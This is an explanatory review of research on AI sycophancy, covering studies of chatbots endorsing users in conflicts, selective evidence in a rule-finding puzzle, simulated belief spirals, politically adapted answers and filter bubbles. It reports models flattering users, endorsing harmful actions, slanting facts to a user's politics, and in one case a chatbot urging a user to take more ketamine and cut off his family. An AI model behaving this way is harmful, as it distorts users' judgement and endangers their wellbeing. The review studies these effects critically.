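| 75% of the time | 1.2 | 64% |
| Always | 1.0 | 60% |

Disagreement remains just as strong as evidence, because a model's automatic replies are never "you're wrong". As long as *s* is below 1, that reply divides his odds by 4 and should cut his confidence to 27 per cent. A user who knows that a model is agreeable should therefore take its objections more seriously than its support.

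Asking again may not help. If the user hears "you're right" three times and assumes the AI is being honest, he will be 99 per cent sure that he is right. But suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that his enthusiasm makes the AI agree automatically every time, and a 50 per cent chance that it has no effect. Then he should be only 69 per cent sure, exactly as sure as he should have been after one answer.

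### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested both how often models side with users and what this does to people. The paper appeared in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, three kinds of message:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, which people had already answered.
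- 2,000 Reddit posts about conflicts in which readers had decided that the writer was at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives the range as 18 per cent for Gemini to 79 per cent for Qwen.
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Among replies that took a clear position, the models endorsed the action in 47 per cent on average.

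The paper's best-known finding is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did. This figure comes from the advice requests and refers to percentage points. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, human advisers endorsed the user in 39 per cent of their clear replies. The models did so in 77 to 94 per cent, with an average of about 87, which is about 48 points higher. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as humans did, which "49% more often" understates.

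However, these percentages exclude replies that were neutral or endorsed the user only by implication, which made up 57 to 86 per cent of the models' replies and 68 per cent of the human ones. Counting all replies, the models explicitly endorsed the user about 25 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 12 per cent for humans. Two of the models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5, did so about as often as humans.

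### The experiments on conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post whose writer had been blamed by readers. In one post, a man had announced his wife's pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. Participants read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong.

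In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Both versions were polite and empathetic.

Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table compares people who got the sycophantic AI with those who got the critical one.

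| | Imagined conflict, varying the tone | Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Sense of being right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.53 (43% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 (28% lower) | −1.03 (21% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic one.

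A warm tone made no detectable difference to these judgements compared with a neutral, machine-like one. This suggests that the reply's verdict influenced participants more than its tone did, and that making a chatbot sound colder would not solve the problem. Participants trusted an AI author less than a human one, but the verdict affected them just as much whichever they thought had written the reply.

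People rated the sycophantic AI's replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, and in the live chats they were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Few seem to have noticed that it was biased. In the live experiment, 7 per cent of its users spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 per cent of those who used the critical version.

The wording of agreeable replies may help to explain this, because a reply can excuse the user while sounding like analysis. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a desire to understand the relationship.

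In the live chats, fewer than 10 per cent of the sycophantic version's messages mentioned how the other person might see things, a much smaller share than for the critical version. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrower focus is one reason people became less willing to make amends. It also resembles what Jain and colleagues call perspective sycophancy.

### What the experiments compared

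The study compared the sycophantic AI only with an AI instructed to disapprove, so some of the difference could come from criticism making people less sure of themselves, rather than agreement making them surer. The researchers did not include a neutral version, partly because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also collected ratings only after the conversation, so the 25 per cent is a difference between the two groups, not a rise in anyone's confidence.

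The live experiment also doesn't show that people became less accurate, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts and nobody established who was at fault. Some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of misjudgement because Reddit readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, although those readers could be mistaken.

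Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded to the paper in a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, published in *Science* in July 2026. Meng accepted that the experiments established a causal link but questioned the comparison with humans. The main objection, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), is that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk to each other in real life, where they also flatter. Meng added that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

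In their reply, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is right, since people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often expect an AI to be neutral. The result held when they used paid online workers instead of Reddit readers. They left open whether friends would agree more or less often than strangers.

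This is a reasonable defence, but the objection affects only the comparison between models and humans. Even if friends flatter as much as chatbots do, a chatbot's flattery can still make someone less willing to apologise. A friend also often knows the other person and, unlike a chatbot, has to live with the consequences of bad advice.

### Political opinions and self-image

Sycophancy can also affect opinions unrelated to the user's own conduct. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants stated their position on an issue such as gun control, and how certain they were, before the researchers randomly assigned them to a condition. This design is stronger than a comparison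 made only after the conversation because it lets researchers measure how far each person moved.

After brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. They also rated themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and further above average in general. An AI that supports someone's view on gun control may therefore raise their opinion of their own judgement, which could make them less likely to check the next answer. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* also reports that people enjoyed these conversations because the chatbot validated them.

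The effect on attitudes seems to require a model instructed to be sycophantic. In a later review of the experiments, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on political attitudes. These models may be too cautious about politics to make people's views more extreme, even if they flatter them about other things.

An AI can also change how people see themselves without agreeing with anything they say. In the experiment that Scientific American reported, people came to describe themselves more like the AI after talking with it (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026, *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*). The researchers had GPT-4o fill in a personality questionnaire, randomly assigned participants to discuss personal or impersonal topics with it, and asked them to rate their own traits before and after the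 conversation.

The people who discussed personal topics shifted towards the same model, so they also became more like one another. Those who shifted more tended to judge the AI's traits more accurately and to feel they shared its outlook, which may be why they enjoyed the conversation more.

This is a change in how people describe themselves, not necessarily in their personality, and it may not last. But people make decisions based on how they see themselves. If an hour with a cheerful chatbot left the man in Leeds thinking he was more outgoing than he is, he might underestimate how lonely he would be in Bristol. A model could have this effect without being sycophantic, even if it disagreed with him about the job.

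### When the AI chooses the examples

A model can mislead a user by choosing which evidence to show, as well as by endorsing their view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats sycophancy as biased sampling. A sycophantic source gives the user examples that would be likely if the user's theory were true, whereas an honest source draws examples from the world as it is.

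Suppose the evidence makes explanation A 60 per cent likely and explanation B 40 per cent likely. Users adopt one or the other in those proportions, tell the AI which, and ask for more evidence. If the AI gives each user only examples that fit their explanation, and users treat these as an unbiased sample, about 60 per cent will eventually be almost certain of A and 40 per cent almost certain of B, whichever is true. Each user feels they have learned a great deal, but the group is no closer to the truth.

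Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "add two each time". Over three rounds, participants stated their guess and their confidence in it, and GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that fitted the true rule.

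| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess, such as 2, 8, 14 | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess, such as 8, 10, 12 | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1 without special instructions had much the same effect as a version that deliberately confirmed every guess. People became slightly more confident, though about 94 per cent of them had not found the rule. Random sequences worked much better, because they included numbers that a narrow guess ruled out.

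Praise was not the main problem. Participants whose AI enthusiastically told them how clever they were, but had no instructions about sequences, had a discovery rate of 11.8 per cent. The rate for the ordinary version was 5.9 per cent, and the difference may be due to chance. A user who learns to ignore compliments would therefore still be exposed to the more serious bias.

The puzzle is artificial, and it gave people no other way to test their guesses. GPT-5.1 may also have treated a request for help with a guess as a request to illustrate it. But people often ask for this kind of help. If the man in Leeds asks for stories of people who were glad they moved to Bristol, he may get ten true stories and learn nothing about how many regretted it.

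### Belief spirals

If the user's growing confidence affects what they say next, the process can feed itself. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this with a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence but starts out trusting the chatbot. The question has two possible answers, such as whether a vaccine is safe or dangerous, and the user begins at 50 per cent. Each round has four steps:

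1. The user states an opinion, choosing between the answers in proportion to their current belief.
2. The chatbot finds two facts. Each has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the true answer and a 40 per cent chance of supporting the false one.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, and makes it up if necessary.
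4. The user updates their belief, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer. In this model, that takes 12 more facts supporting the false answer than the true one, which gives odds of about 130 to 1 (1.5¹²).

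An impartial chatbot almost never caused these spirals. One that was always sycophantic caused them in half of the conversations, because it reinforced the user's first opinion, which was equally likely to be true or false. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10 per cent of its replies caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one. A chatbot that made things up at random caused fewer than a sycophantic one, so false information alone does not explain the result.

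Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them. When the user voices the false belief, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports it 40 per cent of the time. A chatbot that picks the more agreeable of two true facts will report a supporting one 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²). Once the user favours the false answer, most of the true facts they hear will therefore support it. This suggests that citing sources will not be enough to prevent spirals.

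Warning users also helped but did not solve the problem. The researchers simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was. A chatbot that flattered constantly was easy to detect, so this user learned to ignore it. One that flattered up to half the time still caused more spirals than an impartial one. Selectively presented facts were harder for this user to detect than made-up ones, so they caused more spirals.

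The simulated user is an ideal reasoner in most respects, but has no friends, doctor or newspaper to consult and never closes the chat. In real life, consulting another source or leaving the chat could stop a spiral early. The simulation shows that careful reasoning is not enough to protect someone whose only source is a sycophantic chatbot, but it doesn't measure how often real users spiral.

### Evidence that an agreeable AI can still help

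*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest reason to doubt that ordinary chatbots distort decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting share prices and choosing how much to give to someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The *Science* experiments had no comparison group without AI.

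The sycophantic chatbot flattered people and made 63 per cent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had used it ended up further from that leaning than those who had not. The gap between people who had started on opposite sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. The effect was statistically significant in 10 of the 30 decisions, and significant in the opposite direction in only one. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

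A likely reason is that the chatbot told people things they had not considered. It gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's view than against it, which means about 38 per cent of its arguments still went against the user. The formula at the start of this discussion treats an answer as only "right" or "wrong", but real answers also give reasons, and a user can learn from a good reason even when the verdict is biased. In decisions with a correct answer, using the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

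Sycophancy still did some harm. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it moved people away from their initial leanings less, and its effect was no longer detectably different from that of using no AI. A less sycophantic chatbot might have helped more than the ordinary one. People also found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. In the *Science* results, the alternative was an AI that condemned people, so the findings fit together if people like some agreement but not unlimited amounts.

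Neither study refutes the other. People usually have less pride at stake in a share-price forecast than in whether they treated their sister fairly. New information can also easily change a forecast, whereas an AI asked about a quarrel gets nearly all its facts from one of the people involved. Moving away from an initial leaning is not always an improvement either, because the best choice in many of the 30 decisions depended on what the person wanted.

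### Long use and vulnerable users

All of these experiments were short. The number puzzle typically took about five minutes, and the survey with the live chat about 20. The researchers asked people straight afterwards what they would do, but did not check whether they later apologised. A person might calm down overnight, or might return to the chatbot every evening and become more convinced.

Results from short sessions do not show which is more likely. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others did, so experience may help people use its advice well. But those people had chosen to use AI often and may have differed from the rest in other ways. Longer conversations were linked to more drift in self-image, but participants may have talked longer because they already felt close to the AI.

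The experiments also mostly describe average adults. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy affected people's judgements after allowing for age, sex, personality and attitudes to AI, and concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. But the effect they measured was a modest change in how people see a quarrel, so it does not show that everyone is equally likely to develop a delusion. Testing that by experiment would be unethical and impractical.

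Evidence about severe harm therefore comes mainly from individual cases. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases that the Human Line Project had documented by late 2025, and press reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. These reports cannot show how common the problem is, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. They also don't show that sycophancy was the cause, since many of these users also slept badly, took drugs or spent most of the day online.

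Some had no known vulnerability. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and to cut ties with his family, the people most likely to tell him he was wrong. He came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him but carried on, much as some of the forewarned users did in the simulation.

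## Do personalised chatbots create filter bubbles?

Some chatbots change their political answers to suit the person asking. There is much less evidence that this narrows what people know or hardens what they believe, partly because most of the experiments have been short.

The filter-bubble hypothesis is a chain of four claims:

1. The system learns what a person thinks.
2. It selects or frames information to fit that view.
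3. The person therefore meets less material that opposes it.
4. Their beliefs narrow or harden as a result.

The hypothesis fails if any of these is false. For example, a chatbot might learn that a woman opposes immigration and give her slanted answers, yet have no effect on her opinions because she also reads two newspapers and argues with her brother.

### Search engines and social media

Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" to describe how personalised search engines and news feeds might limit people to views they already hold. An echo chamber is similar, but people build it themselves by following others who agree with them. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reviews the research that followed. Some of it found that people avoid opposing views less than the theory predicts, and that some people look for them. Designers also tried making opposing views more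 prominent, which mostly helped people already open to them.

People's own choices can narrow their reading without any personalisation. Sharma and colleagues gave 40 people a search engine that did not tailor results to their opinions. On average, the participants opened 4.5 articles that agreed with their views and 3.3 that did not.

Experiments on social media have had mixed results. Switching off the ranking algorithm on Meta's platforms had no detectable political effect, but *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching on X's algorithm moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. The experiment randomly assigned active American users of X (4,965 of them, according to PsyPost) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. One of the researchers told PsyPost that earlier work had only removed the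 algorithm from people who might have used it for years, by which time its effects could have become lasting.

The result from X shows that a feed can change opinions, but not that it creates a filter bubble. A bubble would push liberals further left and conservatives further right, whereas this feed moved average opinion in one direction.

Feeds can also change how people feel about their political opponents. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users during the 2024 presidential campaign. Those who saw fewer hostile or anti-democratic posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount.

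### How a chatbot differs

A search engine lists many pages and leaves the user to choose, but a chatbot usually writes one answer. This could broaden what people read, because a fair summary of ten articles includes the ones they would have skipped. But if the summary is slanted, the user has no list of alternatives to show what is missing. Ziang Xiao, who co-wrote *Generative Echo Chamber?*, told The Star (*AI echo chambers*, 2024) that people reading an AI summary "think they're getting unbiased, fact-based answers".

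*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes selection bias, where an answer omits one side's facts or arguments, from framing bias, where it uses loaded contrasts or hedges one side's claims more than the other's. For example, "Rents will fall, although some economists disagree" and "Some economists say rents will fall, but others disagree" report the same dispute, but the first gives the prediction more weight. A reader could check whether some economists disagree and still not notice this difference.

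Users also can't easily compare their answers with other people's. As Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, someone who gets a balanced answer from a chatbot cannot know that another user got a partisan one, because the difference shows only when their conversations are compared. Neighbours who buy the same newspaper, by contrast, get the same article.

The question may also be slanted. A user who asks "Why does rent control fail?" is requesting reasons on one side, while a user who asks "Does rent control work?" is requesting reasons on both. A chatbot can therefore give a one-sided answer even if it knows nothing about the user.

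### The "generative echo chamber" experiments

Sharma and colleagues tested how people's questions change when they search with a chatbot. They assigned each American participant one of three subjects: universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities (which limit cooperation with immigration enforcement), or student debt. Participants stated their view, made at least three searches, wrote a short essay and then rated two new articles, one from each side.

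In the first experiment, 115 people used either an ordinary search engine or a neutral chatbot based on GPT-4. Both drew on the same 47 documents for each subject, split roughly equally between the two sides. The second experiment added 148 people, who used chatbots instructed to favour either the participant's side or the opposite side. Each chatbot drew on documents chosen to match the side it favoured. For comparison, the researchers reused the neutral chatbot's results from the first experiment.

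| | Search engine | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot that agreed | Chatbot that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 75 | 73 | 75 |
| Searches for their own side minus searches for the other | 1.5% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
| Essay sentences for their own side minus sentences for the other | 35.4% | 34.8% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Extra agreement with the article on their own side (5-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.51 |
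| Shift towards their own side (6-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

People asked more one-sided questions of the neutral chatbot than of the search engine. Each person made only three or four searches, and with the neutral chatbot they asked, on average, about half a question more for their own side than for the other. With the agreeable chatbot, the difference was about one and a half questions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that conversation encourages people to express opinions, and that people may also adapt to how the other party talks. One participant asked the chatbot to "tell me about the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities".

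The neutral chatbot left people more favourable to a new article on their own side, which could affect what they read next, but it did not make their essays more one-sided or change their stated opinions. The agreeable chatbot had larger effects, though the difference in opinion change between the two narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Participants noticed when a chatbot was biased against them, but they did not rate the agreeable chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

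These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because they used a 2023 model and a single short session. They also tested only the effects of a chatbot's slant, which the researchers chose from each user's survey answer. To create a filter bubble, a real assistant would have to infer the user's view and adapt to it by itself.

### Do chatbots adapt to political views?

Timoneda tested this in 7,500 conversations with six assistants. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned opinion through small talk, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers from 0 to 10. A 10 meant saying that abortion should be legal in all cases, or agreeing with the scientific consensus on climate change.

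| Assistant | Abortion answers that took a position | Range of average positions across user groups | Climate answers: strong sceptics → people who strongly accepted the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 4.82 to 8.40 | 9.98 → 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Too few answers to compare | 9.82 → 9.94 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 0.07 to 4.05 | 6.78 → 8.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | 0.09 to 8.21 | 9.97 → 10.00 |
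| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22% | 6.65 to 8.35 | 9.97 → 10.00 |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | No answers | 9.47 → 10.00 |

GPT-5.5 gave strong liberals a clear case for legal abortion and strong conservatives a compromise. Most of the others usually declined to take a position, but when they took one, it generally shifted towards the user's politics. On climate change, five of the six gave nearly everyone the same answer, although Gemma avoided taking a position in almost half of its answers to sceptics. All six condemned Nazism, even to a sympathetic user.

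A chatbot that refuses a direct question may still not be even-handed. DeepSeek had replied to four statements of users' views before they asked about abortion. Its last reply scored an average of 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals.

A person's filter bubble would be much wider if a chatbot used their opinion on one subject to slant its answers on others. All six assistants could place users on a scale from conservative to liberal, so they had the information to do this. But when the scripted users moved from abortion to gun control, only Grok's answers followed their politics.

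Political labels may have broader effects. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ, in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of questions. This fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. It rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, perhaps because the models already answered as if anyone asking such questions wanted a left-leaning answer.

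Fu and colleagues compared the effects of labels and stated opinions, using 13 models and 450 policy dilemmas. A model that adapted strongly to opinions did not necessarily adapt to labels, or vice versa. When a user supplied both, the shift was usually smaller than the sum of the shifts each caused alone. Developers therefore need to test both, because an assistant that ignores "I'm a conservative" may still follow an argument for lower taxes.

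### Does the news change too?

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used custom instructions or memory to give ChatGPT accounts Republican or Democratic views, and compared them with an account that had no stated views. When they asked for three news stories from March 2025, they found no link between the account's politics and the subjects ChatGPT chose. Its answers about the effects of climate change were also similar across the accounts.

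Questions about values produced larger differences. When the accounts with custom instructions asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT told the Republican one to secure borders and support church programmes, and the Democratic one to invest in education and renewable energy. The study was small, with only one answer per account to most questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

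The researchers sometimes struggled to get ChatGPT to learn the views. It stored nothing when they just repeated the statements up to ten times. After 20 messages, it still hadn't stored the Republican user's opposition to diversity programmes, and it did so only when they told it to remember. OpenAI has since changed how memory works, so this difficulty may no longer prevent ChatGPT from building a political profile of a user.

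*AI Pandering* (2026) found more adaptation. The researchers had language models play users with different politics and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users didn't state their ideology. The chatbots recommended different news sources to different users, and moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. This is more worrying than a difference in political opinions, because a vaccine's safety doesn't depend on whether the user trusts it.

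These findings are compatible if chatbots respond more to a view someone is currently arguing for than to one stored in a profile. But the studies also used different questions and versions of ChatGPT, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

### How much opposing material do people lose?

Even a very slanted chatbot has little effect on what someone reads if they rarely use it for news. The Decoder reports that 10 per cent of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. The figure was 17 per cent among people aged 18 to 24, but only 1 per cent of all respondents called chatbots their main source of news.

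Suppose half the political material a woman reads opposes her view. She then starts getting a tenth of her political reading from a chatbot, and only 20 per cent of what it gives her opposes her view. The overall opposing share falls from 50 to 47 per cent (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20). If the chatbot supplied everything she read, the share would fall to 20 per cent. The same chatbot could therefore have little effect on most people but a large effect on the few who get most of their political reading from it.

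The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. A slanted answer contains less opposing material than a balanced article, but it may contain more than the user would have found alone. That may be why the sycophantic chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested still moved people's decisions closer together.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites evidence that people resist opposing arguments less when a chatbot makes them, because they see the chatbot as less biased and less intent on persuading them. This trust would help a balanced assistant broaden people's views, but it would also make a slanted one harder to resist.

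### Do beliefs harden?

The largest of these experiments on beliefs found no growing gap between the parties. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed policies on subjects such as tax, voting and AI, and the rest discussed travel. Participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

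About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the chatbot had changed their views, but the average gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed (+0.03 points, p = 0.71). Opinions became slightly more spread out (the standard deviation rose by about 0.1 points), but this was not significantly different from the change among people who discussed travel (p = 0.07).

Hewitt and colleagues compared these results with earlier events at which citizens had read balanced material, questioned experts and discussed the same policies in small groups. The gap between the parties shrank by 0.31 points at those events. The chatbots did not widen the gap, but they didn't narrow it as those discussions had. The chatbot conversations averaged ten minutes, and the experiment did not compare personalised chatbots with unpersonalised ones.

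By contrast, *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), a study of Reddit, found that after ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. Discussion also became more civil. Comments written with AI help tended to move towards the position of whatever they were answering. This reinforced agreement between people on the same side and softened disagreement between people on opposite sides.

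This covers a longer period than the experiments, but the people who used AI had chosen to do so. It also measures comments rather than beliefs. Someone who asks ChatGPT to strengthen an argument may post a more extreme version without their own beliefs becoming more extreme.

### Could one model make everyone think alike?

Another worry is that AI makes people too similar. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (2026) that models reduce variety in language, perspective and reasoning. Models learn the most common patterns in their training data, and later training rewards a narrow range of answers. People then adopt the resulting phrases and ideas, which can end up in the next model's training data.

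The evidence is clearest for writing. When models polished Reddit posts, news articles and personal essays, the texts became more alike in complexity and revealed less about their authors' politics, personality, sex and age. This is also a problem for systems that infer a person's thinking style from their writing, since they may be analysing the style of the AI that polished it.

In experiments on creativity, people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, but their ideas were more like other people's. A user may therefore benefit while the group's ideas become less varied.

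Suppose 100 people estimate the cost of a bridge, each with a typical error of £10 million. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the average is typically off by about £1 million. Now suppose everyone consults the same AI, which reduces each person's typical error to £8 million but gives their errors a correlation of 0.25. The average is then typically off by about £4 million (8 × √(0.25 + 0.75/100)), even though each person's estimate has become more accurate.

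Reasoning is harder to measure than writing. Sourati and colleagues note that children from the Menominee, a Native American people, often group animals by how they live together, whereas European-American children tend to group them by species or type. A model that always grouped animals by species or type could make the Menominee approach less common. But much of the evidence concerns the models, or what people write while using them. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack long-term studies of whether people's own reasoning changes.

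They list personalised models as a possible remedy, but doubt that adjustments made after a model's main training can produce deep variety. Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person often produces a stereotype. When researchers asked one for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, it began by saying that it could not see the border.

### How opinions can diverge while reasoning converges

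The two worries are compatible because a model can adapt its conclusion to the user while reaching it the same way for everyone. Suppose a landlord and a tenant both ask about rent control. Each gets a short definition, three arguments under headings and a paragraph on costs, but the landlord's answer concludes against rent control and the tenant's in favour. Their opinions move apart, and both learn to treat the question as a list of costs and benefits. Neither gets much practice with other approaches, such as asking what a city owes people who have lived there for decades.

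Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's study contains a mild example. When they asked how to improve America, ChatGPT recommended better education to the Republican, Democratic and neutral accounts that did not use custom instructions. The purpose it gave the Republican account was to unite people through national history and values, while the purpose it gave the Democratic account was to improve social mobility and combat misinformation.

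Whether opinions converge or diverge may depend on how much information the model has about the user. In Törnberg and Schimmel's tests, all six models leaned left when they had none, which could pull anonymous users in the same direction. When a user claimed to be a conservative, the answers moved right. Better memory could therefore reduce the pressure on everyone to hold the same opinions but increase the risk of separate bubbles. The reasoning in the answers would still vary little unless the assistant adapted that too.

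### What would settle the question?

The best test would be a long field trial that randomly assigns people to three groups. One group would get an assistant with memory and personalisation, another would get the same assistant without them, and the third would carry on as usual. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of personalisation, and the third would show whether using either assistant was better or worse than using neither.

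They would need to measure each link separately:

- To see what the assistant had learned, they could inspect its stored profiles and ask it to guess each person's views.
- To see whether it adapted, they could put the same questions to every participant's assistant and compare the answers.
- To measure exposure, they would need a record of what people read elsewhere, as well as their chats.
- To measure beliefs, they could ask for people's opinions, how certain they were, and the best argument they knew for the other side.

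If personalisation creates filter bubbles, people with the personalised assistant should move further towards the side they started on than people with the plain one. If both groups move in the same political direction, the model is simply biased. People might keep the same opinions but forget the other side's arguments, which a survey of opinions alone would miss. To test whether reasoning converges, the researchers could have participants solve problems without AI at the start and end of the study, and compare how many different methods each group used.

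Such a trial would have to be large. If researchers score each person's change as towards or away from their original side, they would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1²). For a difference half that size, they would need about 6,270. The trial should include both new users and people whose assistants already have years of memories, since the experiments on social media suggest that switching a system off may not undo its earlier effects.

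Some of this work is under way. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a longitudinal field experiment and lists mirroring of users' beliefs as one possibility. AI companies could compare personalised and plain assistants more easily than outside researchers could, because they control the memory systems and could turn them off for randomly chosen volunteers.

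## How can a system counterbalance a user's thinking style?

A system can counterbalance a person's thinking style by asking about what they have left out, suggesting another way to look at the decision, or arguing against them. Questions are the mildest of these. In one experiment, questions broadened people's reflections, but nobody has shown that they lead to better decisions.

### Why help with what a person neglects?

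The argument for counterbalancing is that people gain most from help with what they have overlooked. The man in Leeds has already compared pay and rent, so he would learn little from another table of costs. Asking him whether his partner could find work in Bristol might change his mind.

People seem to overlook many of their own objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then ticked the objectives that applied to them on a list of 28. On average, the 62 students whose answers were usable had thought of 6.0 of the objectives they ticked and missed 7.6. Some of the missed objectives may have been trivial, since ticking a box is easier than thinking of something. But 71 per cent of the students had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest.

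In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students choosing a poster why they had missed so many objectives. About half said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough. In later experiments, people listed more objectives, with no drop in quality, when they were given the names of categories to think about. Challenging people to do better also worked if they were warned that important objectives were missing. Neither method requires knowing the person's thinking style.

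A longer list does not guarantee a better choice, and people also make mistakes in the thinking style they favour. The man in Leeds forgets the extra rent, and an assistant that moved straight on to his feelings would not correct that error.

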